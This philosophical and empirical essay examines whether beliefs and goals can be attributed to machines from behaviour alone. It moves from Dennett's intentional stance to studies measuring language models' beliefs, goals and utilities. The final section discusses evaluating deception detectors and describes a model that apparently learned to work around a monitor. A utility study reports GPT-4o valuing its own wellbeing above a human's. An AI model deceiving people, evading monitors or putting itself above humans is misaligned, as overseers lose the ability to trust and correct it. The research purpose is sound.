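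Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to say more precisely what it takes for a pattern to be real. He prints a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars, and then adds random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than this list, whether or not anyone can find it. By a standard result in information theory, if a share *p* of the dots have the wrong colour, the shortest description has an average length of about

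$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

bits, plus a few to describe the bars. That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it is the full 900, and the bars have disappeared.

People often accept some errors in return for a much simpler description. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell turns or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns or stays off. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could work out its next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she realised that it was playing chess, she could instead look for a good move and expect the computer to make it. She would sometimes be wrong, but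 she might finish much sooner.

Dennett's account allows two equally good interpretations of a person to disagree. Two people might each predict a friend's behaviour well for years, then make opposite predictions about an important decision. Whoever is right this time may have been wrong on earlier occasions when the other person was right. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described the friend's real beliefs.

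### Davidson, the dispositionalists and Fodor

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) classes both Dennett and Donald Davidson as interpretationists. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, since each is evidence for the other, and makes progress by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and consistent. Dennett is willing to apply the intentional strategy even to clams, whereas Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs.

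Davidson and Dennett also disagree about rival interpretations. Davidson compares such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett calls this analogy flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions.

Dispositionalists say that having a belief means being disposed to act, and perhaps to think, in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Stalnaker's version is close to Dennett's view but does not mention interpretation. *An Assessment of a Part of Dennett's Intentional Systems Theory* notes that Dennett called his approach a "holistic logical behaviorism", and argues that it is no more accurate than Gilbert Ryle's earlier work. Eric Schwitzgebel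 also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a machine without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

Jerry Fodor thought beliefs had to be real structures in the brain, written in an internal "language of thought". As Dennett describes this view, everyday talk about beliefs captures a noisy version of a pattern that would be much clearer inside the head. Dennett thinks some version of the view may prove correct, because the brain is finite but can deal with an almost unlimited variety of new situations, and language is the only known model of a system that can represent so much so compactly.

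But Dennett denies that the success of intentional prediction proves Fodor right. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and evolution or learning might likewise produce reasonable behaviour without an internal statement of its principles. Dennett also made a picture much like the one with the five bars by starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly applying a majority rule to small groups of neighbouring dots. Sharp edges appeared even though the procedure had no rule about where to put them.

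This dispute affects whether an engineer could refute a claim about a machine's beliefs by inspecting its internal states. Suppose a navigation program keeps sending drivers towards a closed bridge, and someone says it believes the bridge is open. For Fodor, this is a claim about the program's internal states, so an engineer could refute it by showing that no state plays the role of that belief. For Dennett, the claim would still be true if it was part of the interpretation that best predicts the program's behaviour, even if the engineer found no such state.

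### Two accounts from computer science

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that people can sometimes correctly ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if they do so conservatively, and sometimes need to do so to express what they know about its state. He considers an ascription useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for a machine whose structure people know, such as a thermostat, but most useful for one whose structure they know very incompletely.

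His definition of belief applies to a whole scheme of ascription, which pairs each state of the machine with the sentences the machine believes in that state. Under a good scheme, the machine's beliefs respond sensibly to its inputs and its actions serve its goals. Ascribing beliefs this way doesn't require finding the sentences written inside the machine. But the definition refers to internal states, so applying it strictly takes more than the outside access that Dennett's strategy requires.

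In 1982 Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that computer systems have a "knowledge level". Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electronic circuits up to the symbols that programs manipulate. Newell added a level on top, at which a system is described only by its goals, possible actions and knowledge. Its behaviour can then be predicted from one law, the principle of rationality: if the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action.

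Knowledge in this sense is whatever an observer must attribute to the system for the law to predict its behaviour. It has no structure, and the same knowledge could be stored in many ways, so the observer needs no model of what happens inside the system. Newell admitted that such predictions are often incomplete, for example because several actions may lead to the same goal. They can also overestimate the system. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a machine that knows the rules could in principle work it out, but no machine has the time. To predict which good moves a machine will miss, an engineer has to know how it stores and searches its information.

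### Is it too easy to count as a believer?

Dennett acknowledges the problem that even a lectern's behaviour can be explained by beliefs and goals. If a rational lectern believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would stay put, as real lecterns do. Dennett does not count the lectern as having beliefs, because this interpretation predicts nothing that people did not already know.

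Thermostats are harder to exclude. McCarthy was willing to give one three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Dennett thinks this is too generous if taken literally, because a thermostat has no concept of heat. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also starts to buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. With each addition, it becomes harder to think of anywhere else the device would work. It also becomes more reasonable to say that the device has beliefs about the heat in this particular room, though Dennett sees no single point at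 which real belief begins.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a "unity condition", under which goals should explain a system's behavior only if they unite cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. A thermostat fails because one mechanical explanation covers everything it does. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights, sounds and smells. No single physiological explanation is likely to cover all of these, but the goal of getting food does. This seems the more useful test for deciding how to explain a machine. A simple credit-scoring formula fails it because one calculation explains every score. A program that tries the website, then an email and then a phone call to book the same table is a much better candidate for explanation by its goal.

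### The machine that looks everything up

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone cannot show whether something is intelligent. Two systems might be identical in all their actual and potential behaviour but differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

Block's example is a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation up to, say, an hour long. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and gives the next line. For that hour, it could converse as well as a person. He thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

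Nobody could build such a machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10⁶⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the solar system. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But any real machine that can discuss whatever people bring up must use a more compact method, so an observer can learn something about its insides from its behaviour. This is a good defence of explaining real machines from outside, though it partly accepts Block's point that the insides matter. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues that the machine's failing lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes.

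Someone chatting with Block's machine could predict its replies well by treating it as a person. But if it said something comforting, "a programmer once thought the line appropriate" would be a better explanation than "it wanted to cheer me up." Attributing beliefs and goals to two systems can therefore yield the same predictions about both, even when the resulting explanation is much more misleading for one of them.

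### When the system breaks down

The intentional stance still works when a system has bad information. If the navigation program sends a driver to a closed bridge because its map is out of date, she can explain the mistake as sensible behavior based on a false belief. If it sends her round the same roundabout six times, no plausible belief or goal explains the route, and she has to consider whether the program has a bug.

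Dennett advises an observer to revise her assumptions about what a system knows or wants before she doubts its rationality. If the system proves too irrational, she should switch to the design stance, where she stops treating it as a rational agent and looks for regularities in how it responds. In milder cases, such as when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

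Stich (2011) criticises this reliance on rationality in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981. Suppose that a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer the wrong change. Most people would say that he made an arithmetic mistake. A perfectly rational boy would not make one, so an observer who insisted that he was rational would have to invent strange beliefs about the value of coins. Dennett replied that it may be impossible to say precisely what the boy believed at the time, and that people recognise a mistake by comparing what he did with what he should have done. Dennett may be right, but "he is bad at subtraction" is still a good explanation, which partly describes the boy's design and helps to predict what will happen to the next customer.

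This is a serious limitation for explaining automated decisions, because people most want an explanation when something seems to have gone wrong. An intentional explanation can help them trace a mistake to false information or an unsuitable goal. But if the cause is a fault in the program, the explanation may just make the fault look reasonable.

### Does prediction amount to explanation?

In 1971 Dennett criticized his own method of explaining behavior by beliefs and goals because it can predict what people will do without explaining how they do it. He predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than 900 would say thirty-five. This is a safe prediction, but it doesn't explain how mathematicians multiply, and it would work equally well for Martians who knew arithmetic.

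Dennett concluded that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology", because it assumes the rationality that psychology should explain. He compared this assumption to a loan. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another assumes that the second part can understand messages. She must eventually repay the loan by explaining that understanding in terms of simpler parts that understand nothing.

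However, explaining how a system can be rational is different from explaining why it did one thing and not another. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar for food. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a theory based only on the mouse's past movements predicts that it will take four steps and poke its nose into the air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food will expect a fifth step, because its goal stays the same when the movements needed to reach it change.

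In 1991 Dennett argued that such patterns can also be causal. A "Free Lunch" sign will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to its readers predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. Experimenters can test this by changing the wording and the colour separately.

Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A driver might know that a road is both shorter and prettier, and take it only because it is shorter. An explanation that cited the scenery would make her choice seem reasonable, but it would be wrong. Davidson concluded that the reason that explains an action must also be a cause of it. An observer can sometimes find out which reason it was by changing the circumstances, such as by closing the short road and seeing whether the driver picks the next shortest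 or the next prettiest. An observer who has seen only one journey can do little more than offer a plausible explanation.

### Do language models have beliefs?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 using GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It records what it observes, uses the language model to draw general conclusions from its memories, and plans its day accordingly.

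One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would connect these conversations without the goal. They conclude that the theories of Stalnaker, Davidson and Dennett all imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. They also suggest that each belief could be a sentence in the agent's memory that affects what it does. A person could read these sentences by opening the file, whereas Fodor could not read beliefs in a brain.

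They acknowledge that theories tying desire to pleasure, or belief to conscious experience, may give a different answer. But they think someone could act purely out of duty, without any pleasure, and they argue that humans could know that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether the aliens were conscious.

In 2025 Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further and defended what they call the "whole hog" view, that systems like ChatGPT fully understand language and have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and reject starting with a theory of mind and checking whether a model qualifies. Answering a question suggests knowledge, and knowledge involves belief. They do not think that a description of the mechanism, such as "it only predicts the next word", refutes this, any more than a description of neurons shows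 that people have no beliefs. Nor do they think that models' mistakes and invented facts refute it, since people also make mistakes and invent facts.

In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also wrote about ChatGPT's wants from an interpretationist point of view. If interpretationism is right, we settle what ChatGPT wants by comparing how well different answers predict its behavior. "It wants to help the user" and "it wants to produce likely text" would often predict the same reply, so the informative cases are those where the most likely text would be unhelpful.

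Murray Shanahan thinks that talk of a system's beliefs and goals is harmless as shorthand but easily misleads people when the system is so fluent. Suppose someone asks a language model who first walked on the Moon, and it replies "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, the model has really answered the question of which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast quantity of human writing. He argues that a bare model does not really believe anything, because it cannot check what it says against the world and revise it. Cappelen and Dever would say that he has confused how the system works with what it does.

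Shanahan's argument is strongest against a model that only continues text. He distinguishes the bare model from the systems that people build around it, and accepts that the case for attributing beliefs to a system is stronger when it can consult outside sources or act in the world. Dennett's example of an improved thermostat supports the same view. An agent that looks up train times, finds its train is cancelled and books another responds to the world in a way that a bare model does not.

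In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues also suggested that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. A human player would normally have a particular object in mind. But if the user asks the chatbot to reveal the object, then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. "It is thinking of a teapot" was therefore never a good interpretation, although the conversation alone would not have shown this. A chatbot that first wrote "teapot" in a private note and consulted it before each answer would have a belief about the object. That belief would belong to the whole system, including the note, so anyone who examined only the model might not find it.

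## Measuring beliefs and goals from behaviour alone

Researchers can test a belief or goal attributed to a system by inferring it from some of the system's outputs, then checking whether it predicts outputs they have not yet used. For example, if a chatbot playing twenty questions has settled on a teapot, it should name the teapot every time its answer is regenerated. This is a harder test than finding a belief that fits what a system has already done, which is easy even for an inanimate object such as a lectern. The predictions can be checked even though philosophers disagree about whether success would make the belief real.

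### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this test on nine language models, giving each 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the scientific cases, it read about a survey experiment and judged whether people in one condition would score higher on average than people in the other.

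Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, with the answer given as a number, a point on a five-point scale, or one of five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also asked for a decision but told the model how to make it, in one of three ways. For example, one prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another might state that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. A third might offer a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. Someone who wants the best result on average should say yes to all three once they think the chance of disease is at least 20%. Smolin and Wilder used four such thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%.

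If the model has a degree of belief that the patient is ill, a single number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number *z*, and assume that for each yes-or-no question *j*

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here *a* = 1 means yes. The slope β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely, and a larger β makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. The ratio of α to β sets the threshold at which yes and no are equally likely. If a model has a threshold of 20% for the four-to-one bet and a β of 3, it will accept the bet 8% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.2, and 83% of the time when *z* is 0.3. When the model states a probability as a number, the method treats its answer as a noisy reading of *z*.

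Only *z* can change from one patient to the next, so the formula cannot fit just any set of answers. Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on about four-fifths of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. In each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model responded to them differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones much lower. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

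The formula also predicted decisions in new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted decisions under the third, such as bets when it had been fitted to none. They did the same with domains, fitting it to two and predicting decisions in the other. For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate even when both the instruction and the domain were new. This is the most impressive result, because a statistical quirk in how a model answers questions about kidneys would be unlikely to show up in its answers about werewolves.

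An observer may not need 16 prompts. For the best models, the single answer that stated a probability had more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, but the share was much lower for weak models.

The decisions of a credit-scoring program that calculates one number and compares it with several cut-offs would also be perfectly predictable from that number, so the test does not distinguish systems with beliefs from simple risk calculators. But the language models were not given a score and a list of cut-offs. They had to infer from ordinary English what a bet, a threshold and a missed diagnosis have in common, and the weaker models often failed.

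Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers. An agent planning a holiday needs beliefs about trains, hotels and the weather, and has to revise them as it goes. Inferring those beliefs from its behaviour may be much harder. The researchers also dropped every case in which they could not automatically read all 16 of a model's answers, which left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for one model, Llama 3.1 70B.

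### Beliefs that differ between runs

A language model may reason differently each time it sees the same case. To measure how much this affects its answers, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case was due to differences in the reasoning.

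Beliefs inferred from one run usually helped to predict decisions in another, but beliefs inferred from the same run as the decision generally predicted it better. So an observer who wants to explain a particular decision should ask further questions in the same conversation, after the reasoning that led to it. If she starts a new conversation, she may learn what the model usually believes about such a patient but not what it believed when it made that decision.

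### When models say one thing and do another

Other researchers have found that models' stated confidence is a poor guide to what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked models how confident they were in ordinary question-and-answer tests and found that their answers often didn't match their behaviour in interactive settings, including whether they bet in line with their beliefs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could give useful estimates of their own uncertainty but mostly kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was so heavy that they would have done better to decline.

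In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a more exact test, which Smolin and Wilder later built on. A doctor might say that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnose it in only some of them. If the patients she diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than the rest, she knew something that her 30% estimate left out. An observer can conclude this without knowing how much she minds each kind of mistake, but must assume that she cares only about her diagnosis and whether the patient is ill. If she might also care about something else, such as a patient's name, almost any behaviour would be consistent with almost any belief.

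The researchers applied this test to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, on four medical problems. All 16 combinations failed. The models' decisions always contained information about who was ill that their stated probabilities lacked, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction varied between problems, and for DeepSeek R1 on heart disease it was 22%.

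Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' choices moved in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, and the other six were in between. Even a model that passed both tests might be misreporting its beliefs. If it halved every probability before stating it, its statements would contain just as much information, and its choices would still move in a consistent direction as the stated probabilities rose.

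These results are easier to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem. A model may give an event a 60% probability but reject a bet on it at two to one, even though anyone who believes the event is at least 33.3% likely should accept. The model may require a higher probability before it calls a bet worth taking. Smolin and Wilder found this tendency in weaker models, but little of it in the strongest. An observer who has learned a model's threshold can predict both of its answers from one probability.

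Concordance also leaves out pairs of cases in which a model made the same choice, so it does not penalise a model for answering every question, however low its confidence. A hospital can learn a lot from a model's stated probabilities about which patients the model rates as most at risk, but it has to test separately whether the model will decline to answer when its confidence is low.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

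In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead starts with a person's observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. This is useful when people find a task easier to do than to define. For instance, recording good drivers is much easier than writing down everything that makes them good.

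The program needs to assume something about how well people pursue their goals. Early methods assumed that people always choose the best action. Many later ones assume that people make mistakes at random, with worse actions being less likely. But people also repeat the same mistakes. Someone who misses the gym every week for a year may still want to get fit, but a program that assumes all mistakes are random will infer that she prefers not to exercise.

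Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could work out a person's goals and mistakes at the same time. They use the word "planner" for everything that turns a person's reward into actions, including her biases. If *R* is the reward, *p* the planner and π an account of what she does in every situation, then *p*(*R*) = π. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

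Suppose that a woman always chooses tea over coffee. Here are three explanations:

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Tea |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards | Tea |

Suppose three women each choose a cup of tea. The first likes tea, the second hates it but always picks what she hates, and the third doesn't care and chooses out of habit. An experimenter could swap the cups around to detect a habit of taking the cup on the left, but this would not detect a habit of taking whichever cup has tea in it. For every further experiment, a longer list of habits would give the same results. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know what the woman would do in every possible situation, the observer still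 cannot tell which explanation is right.

Any of the three explanations will predict her next drink, but somebody who wants to please her needs to know which one is right. He should bring her tea if it is the first and coffee if it is the second, but he has no reason to bring her either if it is the third.

It is natural to reply that the first explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, written *K*. Any explanation of a person's behaviour can be turned into a description of the behaviour by adding one short instruction: apply the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. But a programmer can also turn that description into each of the three explanations by adding a few instructions. For some small constant *c*,

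$$K(\pi)-c\;\le\;K(p,R)\ \text{ for every explanation that fits,}\qquad K(\text{each of the three})\;\le\;K(\pi)+c$$

The habit explanation adds an instruction to do what the description says and ignore rewards. The rational explanation adds an instruction to give a reward of 1 for doing what the description says and 0 for anything else, and then take the higher reward. The anti-rational explanation needs only two more minus signs than the rational one. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simplest.

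This preference for short explanations may even count against the one most people would accept. Perhaps the woman likes tea but sometimes takes coffee at work to be polite, and underestimates how badly she will sleep. That explanation is longer because it has to describe her tastes and her mistakes separately. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the accepted explanation is longer, but do not prove it. Their conclusions also require a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which whichever explanation they favoured was a single character.

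They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An observer who takes the intentional stance makes one such assumption when she starts by treating a system as rational. With a machine, she can also look beyond its behaviour to its design and find out what its builders trained it to do. If a chess program was trained to win, it would be perverse to suggest that it is trying to lose and is extremely bad at it.

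### How strongly does behaviour point to a goal?

An observer can ask a more modest question: how much does a suggested goal help to predict what a system does? MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They compare the real mouse with imaginary mice that pursue the cheese more or less strongly but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice between *n* actions, the score is

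$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\ln\tfrac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}$$

where *U* is the suggested goal, *s* is what the mouse sees, *d* is what it does and β is how strongly an imaginary mouse pursues the goal. The score is the amount by which the best imaginary mouse beats a coin toss at predicting the real one. The best one here also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which gives 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

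A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how closely the mouse's movements depend on the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say that anyone who dislikes it can add a minus sign. As with the anti-rational tea drinker, a person still has to judge whether the mouse likes the cheese.

Reaching a harder goal provides more evidence that a program is pursuing it. In another experiment, programs always took the best possible route to a target on a grid. Their scores fell as the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, because a program moving almost at random would also have reached the larger target quite often.

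The score depends heavily on what the observer thinks to measure. If she leaves out the goal a system is pursuing, the system may look aimless. If she counts the system's own actions as possible goals, anything that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would tell us little.

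Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would settle for cheese tomorrow. An experimenter could answer some of these questions by offering the mouse a cracker, but there is always another way to divide up the goal. They also imagine two mice that watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and what each mouse does depends on what it expects of the other. These are good reasons to state which goals an observer compared and in what setting. They do not show that the comparison is subjective, since two observers who compare the same goals in the same setting should calculate the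 same score.

The mouse with a poor sense of smell illustrates another difficulty, which is that failing to reach a goal may show a lack of ability instead of a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random choices}}{\text{best result given the model's abilities}-\text{result of random choices}}$$

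In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. The researchers estimated the model's measuring skills by asking it only to measure a block. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and that the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

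Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all from early 2025 or before, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as not making full use of an ability. The models may also have found it hard to keep a larger task in mind while measuring, which would be another limit on their abilities. The method cannot easily separate these explanations because it tests each skill by itself.

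Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small OpenAI model walk through mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It seems more likely that the model had learned from other games that keys are worth having than that it wanted the key, but its movements alone do not show which is true.

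The researchers also used the model's internal states to reconstruct a rough map of where it seemed to place itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly sensible given that map. A wrong turn may therefore come from a wrong map, and an observer who assumes that the model's map is accurate may attribute the wrong goal to it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests need to be supplemented by examining the model's internals. They also cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and others that differences between the world and a system's representation of it strictly limit what anyone can infer about the system's goals from its behaviour.

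### Putting a value on every outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much language models value hundreds of things, rather than testing one goal at a time. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

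From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² that allows for inconsistent choices. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$\Phi(d),\qquad\text{with}\quad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The formula works only if a model's choices are fairly consistent. If a model prefers parrots to cats, cats to dogs and dogs to parrots, its preferences can't be ranked. Such cycles became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models.

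Mazeika and colleagues then used the utilities to predict other answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This does test the utilities, but only weakly, because it uses one set of answers to hypothetical questions to predict another.

The best-known results are "exchange rates". The researchers asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to the answers. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

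*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries, both with and without a neutral option. The ranking of countries appeared when the models had to choose one. This is a serious problem for the exchange rates, because most people would rather not choose between saving a Japanese stranger and an American one, and if forced to, might choose for a trivial reason. If they made the same choice every time, the formula would turn that reason into a large difference in value. Consistent choices show that something stable guides a model's answers, but not that the model cares about it or would act the same way if it could decline to choose.

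### Why deception is hard to establish

Accusing a system of lying means attributing a belief to it, and accusing it of deception usually means attributing a goal as well. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

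Many things mislead without any strategy. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever it is doing, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe her and fold. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, falls between these cases. It may be manipulating its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in exactly the same way, it has probably just learned a habit.

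Smith and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about a language model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have planned to get round the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of describing certain people harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow. The difference should matter mainly to the developers, because a model that plans to get round monitors may do so in other jobs too.

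Role-play makes deception harder to identify from behaviour. Chatbots are usually honest by default, so researchers who need examples of deception often put a model into a story that encourages it to lie. The model's words can then be the same whether it is trying to mislead someone or following an instruction to play a liar, like an actor who doesn't mean to fool the audience. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such role-play counts as strategic deception.

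A story can also change what a model seems to believe. An auditor can check for a lie by asking the model the same question in a neutral conversation, but a different answer doesn't prove that the model lied. Suppose a model reads in its prompt that a ladder has passed a new safety test, and it tells a customer that the ladder is safe. In a neutral conversation, it says that ladders of this type often break. It may have lied to the customer, or it may have believed the prompt. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning suggests that even two conversations with the same prompt can lead to different beliefs. The auditor could avoid this problem by asking in the same conversation, but a model that has just lied to a customer might lie to her as well.

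Researchers could look only for false statements and ignore intentions, but they would still need to know what the model believed when it made them. They could also read its written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues considered a sound source of labels for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. If researchers train a model to mislead people on cue, as in some auditing games, they know what it will do but not whether it does so by habit. Access to a model's internal states does not remove the difficulty, because developers need correctly labelled examples of deception and honesty to test a detector that reads those states.

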